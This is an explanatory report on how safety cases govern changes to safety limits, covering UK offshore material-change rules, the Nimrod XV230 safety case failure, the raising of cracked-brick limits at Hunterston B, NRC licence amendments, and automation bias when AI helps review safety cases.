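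At least three months before a "material change", or less if the regulator allows, the operator must send the regulator a copy of the case with the proposed revisions clearly marked. The revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it, so an operator that has heard nothing after three months must still wait. The regulator is now the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, according to Oil & Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. Under its previous name, it was a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator.

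The regulations give only a few examples of material changes, such as moving a production platform to a new location. Under HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011), written for the previous regulations, a change is material if it is likely to alter the basis on which HSE accepted the original case. The current official guidance keeps this test, as quoted in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* by OEUK, the industry's trade body. The operator makes the initial judgement, but HSE may challenge it, call in the case or order a revision. To make discussions about materiality easier, OEUK grades typical changes on a five-step scale from "Yes" to "No".

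A threshold change does not automatically count as material. The 2015 regulations do require a safety case to describe the main design requirements of the installation, including "any limits for safe operation or use". An operator that moves one of these limits therefore makes its own safety case out of date. Whether it needs the regulator's acceptance depends on what the move does to the risk of a major accident. If the hypothetical pressure vessel stood on a platform, the test might work out like this:

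| Change to the vessel | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trip raised from 93 to 94 bar so that the AI optimiser can run hotter | Almost certainly | The plant needs the trip more often, so the accepted risk figures no longer hold |
| Trip lowered from 93 to 92.6 bar after a new calculation of drift | Probably not | The protection works as before, with more margin |
| Optimiser installed, trip left at 93 bar | Probably | HSE's examples include new technology and greater operational complexity |
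| Optimiser retrained, trip left at 93 bar | Depends on the accepted case | A case that relies on one version's behaviour would need revising |

Because the offshore test depends on the risk and not on which number has moved, it can catch an optimiser that runs the plant closer to an unchanged limit, which the proposed rule would miss. But the test leaves the operator to judge whether a change is material. An operator that wrongly decides a change is immaterial may make it without asking, and HSE can object only if it finds out. The timetable would also be awkward for AI. If a supplier retrained the optimiser every month, and each retraining counted as material, the operator would usually have about three versions waiting for a decision.

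### What the evaluations found

HSE tried early on to measure the regime's effect, in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Its staff took 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. Across the 13 installations, estimated deaths fell from four a year before the work to 1.19 afterwards, a drop of about 70 per cent.

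Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. On one of them, a steel platform from 1978 with 155 people on board, a worker's estimated risk of being killed dropped from about 1 in 260 a year to 1 in 1,200. At the other ten installations combined, predicted deaths fell by only about 0.5 a year. One of these had started production only in 1993, and its operator still found ways to cut the risk by more than half.

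All these numbers are predictions by the companies that wrote the cases. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out in a comparison of before and after. That is reasonable for an error that affects both figures equally, such as a wrong estimate of how often ships hit platforms, but not if the companies were too optimistic about how well their improvements would work.

HSE also said that it could not separate the effects of the regulations from those of other changes at the time. Owners were rebuilding the oldest platforms partly for commercial reasons, and the disaster had frightened the industry. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Since that report had recommended the regulations, the companies would have struggled to tell the two influences apart.

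The evaluation's records of the reviews are better evidence. They show at least that HSE was reading the cases. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems that they had to resolve before it would accept a case, and another 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Changes that followed included new equipment and better fire protection on escape routes. The whole exercise had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

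Researchers from Aberdeen University also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers. About 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than a fifth believed that HSE wrote the cases, so some of that confidence was based on a misunderstanding.

HSE's 2020 review also relied on opinions. It reported that 95 per cent of industry respondents, 86 per cent of workers' representatives and 93 per cent of HSE inspectors considered the regime the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. They knew the industry well, but most had worked for years within the regime they were judging. They thought the 2015 regulations had maintained worker protection but not necessarily improved it. They also complained that safety cases were becoming so long and complex that they were losing effectiveness.

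Counting disasters would not show whether the new regime worked either. If the old regime would have produced an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha once every 30 years on average, a new regime that was no safer would still have a 37 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. Gas leaks and small fires happen often enough for researchers to compare their rates with those in a similar country that had kept detailed rules. This would help to separate the effect of safety cases from that of better technology, but neither evaluation attempted it.

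### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force used the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, for decades. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. The fleet had a completed safety case, in which the aircraft was judged safe.

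Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. His inquiry was separate from the earlier review of the safety case, which had failed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer, by then BAE Systems. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, helped write it, and very few knew it existed. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* dates the work to 2001–2005 and puts its cost at £400,000.

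The Nimrod safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, when it had flown for so long that people took its safety for granted. A safety case written that late cannot influence the design, but it can still identify hazards. This one listed the fire risk around the hot pipe, which proved fatal, as Hazard H73, but nobody had assessed it properly.

According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". An open hazard is one that nobody has yet shown to be under control, and an unclassified hazard has no agreed risk rating. The figures overlap, because hazard H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for approval.

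QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and should have caught this. *The Nimrod Review* found that QinetiQ had neither read BAE Systems' reports nor checked the work in any other way before signing it off. Haddon-Cave says the final approval took place during a PowerPoint session. A reviewer who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have stopped it by reading the list of hazards and asking why two in five were still open.

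QinetiQ, which looked independent on paper, worked for the ministry's project team. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the inquiry as naming that team among those who drew up the case. The proposed rule bars reviewers from answering to anyone who wrote the case, so it would arguably have disqualified QinetiQ. But a different reviewer would not have helped much if it had also left the reports unread. The rule would need to require proof that the reviewer had done the work, such as a written answer to every open hazard.

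In November 2004, while the safety case was in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The inquiry said this should have been a "wake up call". A safety case with explicit triggers for a new review would have listed such a rupture, and somebody would have had to reassess H73.

BAE Systems said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the safety case was defective whatever started the fire, because the open hazards were on record.

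### What Haddon-Cave recommended

The government accepted almost all of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's speech *Piper 25* (2013). One result was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, counts it among the inquiry's most significant outcomes.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short case for its whole life and one register of risks. He also wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

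These recommendations are in some tension with independent review. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case, and a regulator that owns a document is badly placed to criticise it. Bringing the writing in-house is meant to avoid relying on consultants who may never have seen the aircraft. An operator could write its own case and still send it to outsiders for review, which is roughly what happens offshore.

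Cullen had already heard several of these complaints when he led another inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Cullen had recommended safety cases for oil platforms, and he was warning about their decline into paperwork several years before XV230 caught fire.

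### Criticisms of the method, and the replies

Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and then concluded that it was. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general version of this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson preferred that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a conventional hazard analysis.

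Defenders of safety cases have mostly accepted the point and changed the method. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, told the Nimrod inquiry's chairman that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where they are not. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby went further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), under which the author looks for defeaters and records in the case how each one was resolved or why it remains.

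The Nimrod process lacked a person whose job was to argue that the aircraft was dangerous, and a rule that nobody could approve the safety case until someone had answered that person. Its failure suggests that these are the changes that would matter most. A better way of recording doubts would have added little, because the doubt about the hot pipe was already in writing. Kelly identifies the same gap in an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, arguing that attacking a safety case takes different skills from building one, and that those skills are often missing.

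An author with an open mind can still reason badly. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues, sorts fallacies found in real safety arguments into types that authors and reviewers can check for. In an example from Kelly that closely fits the Nimrod, a diagram contains the claim that the designers have acceptably dealt with every identified hazard, and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the details are less simple.

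Diagrams are meant to expose gaps like this, and they probably do when the argument is short. But Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and he warned of "false comfort in complexity". For a threshold change, a reviewer could reasonably insist on a one-page argument with the supporting calculations attached.

Critics also say there is little evidence that safety cases work. The offshore evaluations do not refute this criticism, because HSE measured predictions and opinions. HSE's notes to operators show that reviewers can find faults, and the review of the Nimrod safety case shows that they can miss a fatal one, but neither gives a success rate. Researchers could estimate one by inserting known errors into realistic safety cases and counting the errors that reviewers find. For comparison, another group could use a different method on the same material.

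The argument over safety cases has now moved to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is objecting to "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that Haddon-Cave condemned. Their account of what a safety case should be is fair, but it is less convincing as a defence, because the Nimrod case was also supposed to be a proper one, and the people who wrote it worked in an industry with far more practice at safety cases than AI developers have.

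Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method. He told the nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" when people used them properly, and compared them to a motorcycle that needs constant maintenance.

### AI as author and reviewer

Language models can produce long, fluent documents with almost no human effort, so they could easily make the problem of paper safety worse. They could also help with the tedious work that QinetiQ neglected, such as reading every page and listing every open hazard.

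Experiments on safety cases themselves have been small. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Usman Gohar and colleagues asked a language model to find defeaters in the safety arguments for two systems, and it found some that experts already knew about and some plausible new ones. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2025), Oluwafemi Odu, Alvine Belle and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo write arguments by fitting details of a system into a template written as formal rules. The models could follow the templates, but they misunderstood some of the relationships between elements and did worse than human experts. Both teams used models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may do better.

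People could still stop checking an AI's work even if the models improved. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, to reviews of nuclear safety documents. A reviewer can miss a problem because the AI did not flag it, or accept a wrong finding despite contrary evidence. Few nuclear regulators use AI for this on a large scale, so they can provide little direct evidence. Stein draws mainly on medicine, where researchers have run controlled trials.

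In a randomised study across 13 American states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without help from an AI model. Accurate help improved their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it to 11.3 points below their unaided level. Explanations of the biased model's output hardly helped, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below that level. In another study, deliberately wrong computer advice reduced trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces from 57 to 48 per cent.

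Language models have produced larger gains. In a randomised trial using a test scenario about chest pain, help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. If safety case reviewers responded the same way, AI help would improve the average review.

An average is a poor guide here, though, because a safety case review can find 50 minor faults and still fail if it misses the equivalent of H73. With the smaller gain from the 13-state study, 2.9 points, and the loss of 11.3 points from biased advice, clinicians would gain more than they lost as long as fewer than about one case in five involved bad advice. But a model is most likely to be wrong about the unusual hazards, because it has seen fewer examples of them.

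Adding more reviewers would not necessarily solve the problem either. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because everyone assumed that someone else had checked. A sense of personal accountability reduced errors, but having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. This favours having one named reviewer sign for each part of the argument for a threshold change, rather than having a committee approve the whole.

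Stein is most concerned about reviewers who routinely see the AI's output before they have formed their own view. A reviewer of the pressure vessel's case could list the main doubts before running the model to see what the list had missed. Stein also recommends regular practice at reviewing without AI, so that people keep the skills to notice when it is wrong. Pilots become less prone to automation bias when instructors deliberately make the automation fail during training than when instructors only warn that it might. A regulator could train reviewers in the same way, by occasionally adding a false finding to the AI's summary, or removing a genuine hazard from it, and seeing whether they notice.

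## How the limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston B was raised

At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station on Scotland's Ayrshire coast, the threshold was the number of cracked bricks that a reactor core could safely contain. The process for raising it was close to what the proposed rule would require. The operator, EDF Energy, wrote a safety case, outsiders reviewed it, and the new limit had no effect until they agreed. Unlike the independent adviser on the Nimrod, who signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it, the regulator's inspectors read the case closely, refused to accept part of it until they had more evidence, and published their reasons.

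### Why cracked bricks matter

Hunterston B had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, a design found only in Britain. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes each core as about 3,000 graphite bricks, each 825 millimetres high, locked together by keys that fit into slots called keyways. The fuel sits in vertical channels through the bricks, and gas flowing past it carries the heat away. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide into separate channels to stop the nuclear reaction.

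Decades of radiation make graphite shrink, and stress builds up at the keyways until a brick cracks from top to bottom. Because the bricks are hollow, one crack leaves a brick in a single piece, and if the crack is narrow the brick behaves much as it did before. A second crack splits it in two. Enough split bricks could let a channel bend, which might stop a control rod from going in. Fragments could also break off and block the flow of gas to the fuel.

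Each reactor has 81 control rods. Twelve of them are more flexible than the rest and can shut the reactor down without the others, and a nitrogen system can then keep it shut down. EDF treated the flexible rods and the nitrogen system as a backup, and its safety case depended on all 81 rods going into the core.

### The two limits

Until 2018, EDF's operational allowance, the most cracked bricks it intended to run with, was 350. EDF had also shown by analysis that the core would still function with 700, which it called the "currently established damage tolerance level". The gap between the two figures was a margin, roughly like the gap between the trip setpoint and the analytical limit of the hypothetical pressure vessel.

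EDF can look inside the channels for cracked bricks only when the reactor is shut down. It normally inspects at least a tenth of the channels and estimates the number of cracked bricks in the rest. No gauge shows the total, as one does for pressure, so no automatic trip can act on it. EDF instead controls cracking by limiting how long the reactor runs. It forecasts how fast the cracks will spread, and shuts the reactor down for another inspection after it has produced an agreed amount of energy, measured in terawatt-days. A year at 80 per cent power produces slightly less than half a terawatt-day.

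ONR's graphite inspector called the levels of 350 and 700 "arbitrary" in ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020). Neither marked the point at which a rod would stick. EDF picked a level of damage it expected to stay below and showed that the core could tolerate twice as much.

### What the cameras found in March 2018

Before inspecting Reactor 3 in March 2018, EDF told ONR what it would do about each possible result. If the sample contained more than 13 newly cracked bricks, EDF would need a new safety case before restarting. It found 25, according to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019). Fourteen had cracked from the keyway as expected. Those cracks had then set off cracks in 11 other bricks, an effect that EDF's forecasting model, CrackSim, did not allow for.

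The estimate for the whole core was 377, according to The Ferret's *Cracks in Hunterston nuclear reactor predicted to rise to 1,000*. This was above the allowance but well below the tolerance. After consulting ONR, EDF kept the reactor shut.

That summer EDF inspected 38 more channels, chosen because they were near known cracks, and found 70 cracked bricks in 26 of them. It looked again at 17 channels from the March sample to check whether bricks were still cracking in the idle reactor, and most had not changed. EDF also found that some bricks had partial cracks that might eventually split them into three or more pieces, and that some had shed small pieces of graphite. The existing safety case did not explicitly justify running with bricks in three or more pieces, and ONR told EDF that any new case would have to deal with the debris.

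EDF then added the newly discovered kind of cracking to CrackSim. In the first version of its new case, it estimated 505 cracked bricks in the core, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Data from Reactor 4 later raised this estimate to 570, although Reactor 3 had not run in the meantime. The same data lowered the estimate for bricks with two or more cracks from 46 to 38.

### Reactor 4 restarts first

EDF shut down Reactor 4 for inspection in October 2018. Its core had operated for about nine months less, and EDF estimated that it had 319 cracked bricks, again at 99.9 per cent confidence. This was within the allowance of 350, but the number would soon have exceeded it if the reactor had run again. In its new safety case for Reactor 4, EDF raised the allowance to 700 and the tolerance to 1,331.

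The figure of 1,331 describes a hypothetical core rather than a measured one. EDF assumed that every brick had cracked in five layers of the central region, plus a fifth of the bricks in a sixth layer. That implies 256 bricks per layer, since five layers make 1,280 and a fifth of another adds 51. EDF then used computer models to test whether the rods would still go into such a core.

Doubling the allowance also changed less than it seemed to, because most of the increase was for bricks with a single crack, which distort a channel the least. The old allowance of 350 bricks could include up to 180 with two cracks, and the new allowance of 700 could include up to 200 with two or more.

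In August 2019, ONR agreed to let Reactor 4 run for about four months. ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) states that the reactor's longer-term condition "remains uncertain" and that EDF would have to justify any further operation. The most reassuring evidence was that, even after those four months, Reactor 4 should be less cracked than Reactor 3 already was, and EDF had inspected Reactor 3 extensively. EDF could not use that argument for Reactor 3, because no other reactor of its type had reached the same state.

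### The case for Reactor 3

For Reactor 3, EDF kept the tolerance of 1,331 and dropped the operational allowance. To support this, EDF made a cautious prediction of the cracking after six months and showed that the core would still work with much more cracking than that. It then argued that the margin between the two levels was large enough to cover what it did not know.

| Kind of brick | Predicted after 6 months | Predicted after 12 months | Tolerance |
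|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, 6–12 mm wide | 109 | 224 | 831 |
| One crack, over 12 mm wide | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |
| Three or more cracks (also counted in the row above) | 9 | 14 | 100 |

About three-quarters of the 781 bricks would have a single crack less than 6 millimetres wide. The margin was much larger for the bricks that matter most, where the tolerable number was about six times the predicted number.

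ONR made EDF update the CrackSim forecast with the latest inspection results from Reactor 4, and it had statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory produce their own. The statisticians predicted 760 cracked bricks after six months, including 45 with two or more cracks, which was close to EDF's result. But they expected 24 bricks with three or more cracks, while EDF expected nine. Nobody had yet seen such a brick, so there was little data behind either figure. The graphite inspector took this as a reason to allow only short periods of operation.

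The same inspector thought that dropping the allowance had "no practical consequence", because EDF still had to stop after about six months and write a new case before running again. This is mostly right. The allowance had not stopped Reactor 3 from exceeding 350 cracked bricks, because nobody knew that it had until the inspection, but the station can measure how much energy a reactor has produced. However, the public lost a simple number to compare with the results of the next inspection.

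Nobody knew exactly where the cracked bricks were, so EDF's model scattered them at random. In earlier studies, an occasional arrangement had bent a control rod channel about twice as much as the others. EDF ran fifty arrangements and found no more of these outliers. The inspector still considered them plausible, and asked whether the margin would be large enough if the bending doubled. In normal operation it would, because the margin was about a factor of five.

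A fault studies inspector examined the cooling. Two independent studies suggested that the fuel's metal cladding would not melt if debris blocked about 17 per cent of the gas flow into a fuel element, and that a 24 per cent blockage would be only slightly worse. EDF also presented arguments about where loose graphite was likely to travel, but the graphite inspector found these "inherently subjective". ONR therefore gave more weight to the consequences of a blockage and assumed that a serious one could happen about once in 10,000 years of operation.

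### Counting the damage from an earthquake

The control rods also have to go in during an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years. While preparing the new case, EDF found two mistakes in its earlier analysis that had made the core look safer than it was. Its model had not properly included the rocking of the building, and the keys at the ends of the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. When EDF corrected these mistakes and used more cautious figures for the building, a simulated earthquake overloaded about 400 key connections at the ends of bricks and about 100 along their sides.

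The Ferret reported these as 500 additional cracks, but they are overloaded connections, and most of them would not produce a brick of the dangerous kind. Adding all 500 to the predicted 781 would therefore overstate the total, giving 1,281, only 50 short of the tolerance. About half of the 400 were in the upper layers, where the bricks were still whole and an overload would at worst leave a brick with one narrow crack. The other half were in the middle layers, where many bricks had already cracked and an overload could split one into separate pieces.

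The earthquake might therefore create about 200 more bricks with two or more cracks. The tolerance for these bricks was 300. In its original submission, EDF predicted that there would be 71 after six months, so the total would have been 271, before counting any damage from the 100 connections along the sides.

EDF argued in general terms that its assumptions were cautious enough to cover this. ONR's inspectors did not accept that argument, and the graphite inspector would not continue the assessment until EDF had quantified the margin. ONR rated the original submission amber because of how much extra evidence it needed.

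EDF then estimated that the end keys were about 50 per cent stronger than it had assumed in its submission. On that basis, it expected fewer than 50 extra split bricks from the end keys and no more than 50 from the side keys. Adding these to the updated forecast of 49 gave a total of about 150, half the tolerance.

The revised estimate deserves some suspicion, because EDF responded to a doubt about its margin by changing an assumption in its own favour. It replaced the lowest result from a set of strength tests with one from the middle of the range. The inspector noticed that the results varied because the tests used different arrangements of keys, so the middle result was not simply a best estimate. The inspector accepted the figure partly because even the lowest result would not have reduced the margin by much. Other assumptions were pessimistic. For example, the model ignored friction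 between the bricks and assumed the graphite was about a year older than it would be at the end of the run.

The figure of 1,331 had not changed since the Reactor 4 case in 2019, but EDF could no longer show spare margin beyond it. In the new analysis, which used cautious assumptions, the smallest margin for the control rod channels at 1,331 ranged from 1 to 1.8 across ten simulated arrangements, and a value of 1 means that no margin is left.

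### Who had to agree

Every British nuclear site licence has a standard set of conditions, and two of them govern a change like this. Licence condition 23 requires the operator to write a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits that the case depends on, which are called operating rules. Licence condition 22 requires the operator to have arrangements for controlling modifications and to grade each one by its significance for safety.

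EDF grades a modification by how serious the consequences could be if it were designed or carried out badly. The case for Reactor 3 was in Category 1, the highest grade, and EDF needed ONR's formal agreement before acting on it. Running with more cracks than the old case allowed counted as a modification, even though EDF would not alter any bricks, because it changed the basis on which the reactor was considered safe.

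EDF's internal independent assessors and its nuclear safety committee reviewed the case, and ONR checked that they had. ONR's civil engineering, graphite and fault studies inspectors then each had to support the proposal. On 27 August 2020, ONR's project inspector recommended that ONR agree to about six months of operation. Reactor 3 needed a separate consent to start up after its statutory maintenance shutdown.

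ONR can step in when it has doubts about a change, whoever proposes it. ONR's *Agreement to EC 367341* (2020) describes how it did so for the next run of Reactor 4. ONR asked EDF for the safety case and then imposed a "hold point", which barred EDF from restarting the reactor until ONR agreed.

The proposed rule has no grading, so every change to a critical threshold would get a full review. Hunterston B gives an idea of how long that can take. EDF first submitted a case for Reactor 3 in June 2019 and got permission about fourteen months later to run it for six months. That delay may be reasonable for a cracked reactor core, but not for every small change to a setpoint.

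### The last runs

EDF inspected Reactor 4 again in January and February 2020, after its four-month run, and found no new bricks with two or more cracks. In September 2020, ONR agreed to about six more months of operation. The forecast was 767 cracked bricks by the end of that run.

In April 2021, ONR agreed to a final run of about six months for each reactor. By then, according to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021), EDF had renamed the tolerance the "damage tolerance boundary" and raised it to 1,900 cracked bricks, more than 60 per cent of those in the core. The forecasts were 947 for Reactor 3 and 929 for Reactor 4. No inspection had yet found a brick with three or more cracks, so the forecasts had been cautious at least on that point.

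ONR made the restart depend on satisfactory results from inspections that spring. It then allowed both reactors to return to service, and EDF closed the station permanently in January 2022. The uneventful final runs are weak evidence that the earthquake analysis was right. The earthquake that EDF had to plan for has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, so the reactors would almost certainly have finished safely even if the analysis had been wrong.

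Four stations with advanced gas-cooled reactors were still generating in 2025 and 2026: Hartlepool, Heysham 1, Heysham 2 and Torness. The same licence conditions apply to them, but each has its own graphite safety case. EDF therefore cannot simply carry over the figure of 1,900 from Hunterston B and has to justify continued operation as the bricks age.

### Were the goalposts moved?

In The Ferret's report, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament accused ONR of "continuously moving the safety goalposts". Ross Greer, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, objected to power stations rewriting their safety rules every time a reactor exceeded them. The limits did loosen a great deal, though not steadily.

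| Safety case | Operational allowance | Tolerance, all cracked bricks | Tolerance, two or more cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in March 2018 | 350 | 700 | 350 |
| Reactor 4, 2019 | 700 | 1,331 | 400 |
| Reactor 3, 2020 | None | 1,331 | 300 |
| Both reactors, 2021 | None | 1,900 | 600 |

EDF replied that its critics did not understand how safety cases develop with new evidence, and that safety depended on more than the number of cracks. The last column of the table partly supports this. In 2020, when the earthquake analysis became more severe, the headline figure stayed the same but the tolerance for the worst bricks fell. By 2021, however, that tolerance had doubled.

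ONR said that EDF had always intended to raise the limit as its methods of analysis improved, and that ONR had understood this. The record shows that EDF planned the increase before it broke the limit. It had drafted three additions to its safety case to raise the limit before the inspection of March 2018, but ONR had approved none of them. The graphite inspector had told EDF that a higher limit would need better modelling of earthquake damage.

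That answers the charge of bad faith, but a more serious objection is that an operator whose case fails can refine its analysis and try again, and has every reason to start with the assumptions that hurt its case most. If it can keep doing this until the case passes, review may make ever looser limits look credible without ever blocking one. EDF did report two mistakes that counted against it, which is evidence that it was not only looking for results in its favour, but each of these cases still ended in agreement.

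In 2020, the graphite inspector anticipated part of this problem, warning that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability". Cautious assumptions had kept the safety cases robust so far, but EDF would probably have to drop some of them for later cases to pass. The inspector therefore wanted EDF to identify the main cautious assumptions and uncertainties in any further case and try to quantify their combined effect.

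This is roughly what happened with friction. In 2020, the inspector trusted the margin partly because the model left out friction. In 2021, EDF added friction to the model, along with a revised earthquake and a better representation of badly cracked bricks, and the tolerance rose to 1,900. Including friction is more realistic, and ONR's specialist approved the value EDF used, but friction no longer provided extra margin beyond what the model counted. On the other hand, EDF returned to its original, lower figure for the strength of the keys. ONR was satisfied with EDF's response to the warning, although its decision report gives no figure for the combined effect.

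Before the March 2018 inspection, EDF and ONR had the best protection against this kind of drift, an agreed consequence for finding more than 13 newly cracked bricks. When the inspection found 25, nobody could argue that 25 had been acceptable all along, and Reactor 3 stayed shut for nearly two and a half years. The tolerance had no such protection, because the published cases do not name a level of cracking at which EDF would have to stop asking for a higher one.

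## How American reactors change their operating limits

EDF could replace the limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston B by writing a new safety case and getting ONR's agreement. At an American reactor, the most important limits are part of the operating licence, in an attachment called the technical specifications, so the operator has to amend the licence to change one. The NRC has lighter procedures for limits outside the licence, and since 1988 it has let operators move some limits out of it.

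### The limits in the licence

Section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, lists what the attachment must contain. The operator derives it from the safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant and calculates how it would withstand accidents. If the hypothetical pressure vessel were part of a reactor, its technical specifications might include these:

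| Type of specification | Example for the vessel | What the operator does if the plant fails to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Pressure stays below 100 bar | Shuts down, and restarts only when the NRC authorises it |
| Limiting safety system setting | The trip acts at or below 93 bar | Takes appropriate action, which may mean shutting down |
| Limiting condition for operation | At least two of three pressure sensors work | Shuts down, or follows a remedy that the specifications allow |
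| Surveillance requirement | Staff calibrate the sensors every 24 months | Usually treats the sensors as out of service |

The operator must also submit a summary of the reasons for the limits. This summary does not become part of the specifications, so the licence fixes the limits but not the reasons for them.

Section 50.36 also has a written test for which conditions belong in the licence, and the proposed rule would need a similar test for its critical thresholds. The section requires a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria. These cover instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor's cooling circuit, starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, equipment that the plant relies on to control an accident, and equipment that experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant to public safety. Without such a test, the licence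 could end up covering everything. Under a provision for the oldest licences, if a reactor has no designated technical specifications, its entire safety analysis report counts as its technical specifications.

### Amending the licence

To change a technical specification, the operator applies for a licence amendment and explains why the plant would still be safe. It also assesses whether the change involves a "significant hazards consideration", which means the change could significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the operator has already analysed, could create a new kind of accident, or would significantly reduce a margin of safety.

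If the answer to all three questions is no, the NRC can issue the amendment before holding any hearing that a member of the public requests. The answers affect only this timing, and NRC staff still review the technical case, usually send the operator questions, and write their own safety evaluation before they approve the amendment. The NRC has long aimed to finish most of these reviews within about a year.

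Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, is a recent example. Neutrons from a reactor's core gradually make its steel vessel more brittle, and brittle steel can crack if the pressure is high while the metal is cool. The technical specifications therefore include curves showing the highest safe pressure at each temperature while the reactor heats up or cools down. As the steel ages, the operator needs new curves, which generally allow less pressure at a given temperature.

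The NRC has issued amendments with new curves for all three Oconee reactors, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026), a website's summary of an official notice published that June. The curves are valid for 72 "effective full power years", the amount of radiation the vessel would receive in 72 years at full power. That is enough for 80 years of operation at an average of 90 per cent power. The operator can track this quantity, so it is clear when the approval runs out. The change is more important than "paperwork" suggests, because the curves protect the reactor vessel from fracture, and a plant's emergency cooling is not designed to cope with a ruptured vessel.

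The same notice gave the public until 23 July to comment on other amendments that were still proposals, and until 24 August to request a hearing. The NRC can act before the comment period ends if waiting would force a plant to reduce power or shut down.

A license amendment, like the British process at Hunterston B, is close to what the proposed rule would require. The main difference is that the NRC reviews the change against an existing safety analysis instead of requiring a complete claims-and-evidence argument each time.

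### Screening everything else

A plant has thousands of settings, procedures and pieces of equipment that its safety analysis report describes but its technical specifications do not mention. Section 50.59 of the regulations lets the operator change these without asking, provided that the change does not require a new technical specification and meets none of eight criteria. The criteria are in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. In plain terms, the operator needs an amendment if the change would:

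1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. do the same for the consequences of an analysed malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis;
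7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from a calculation method that the safety analysis report describes.

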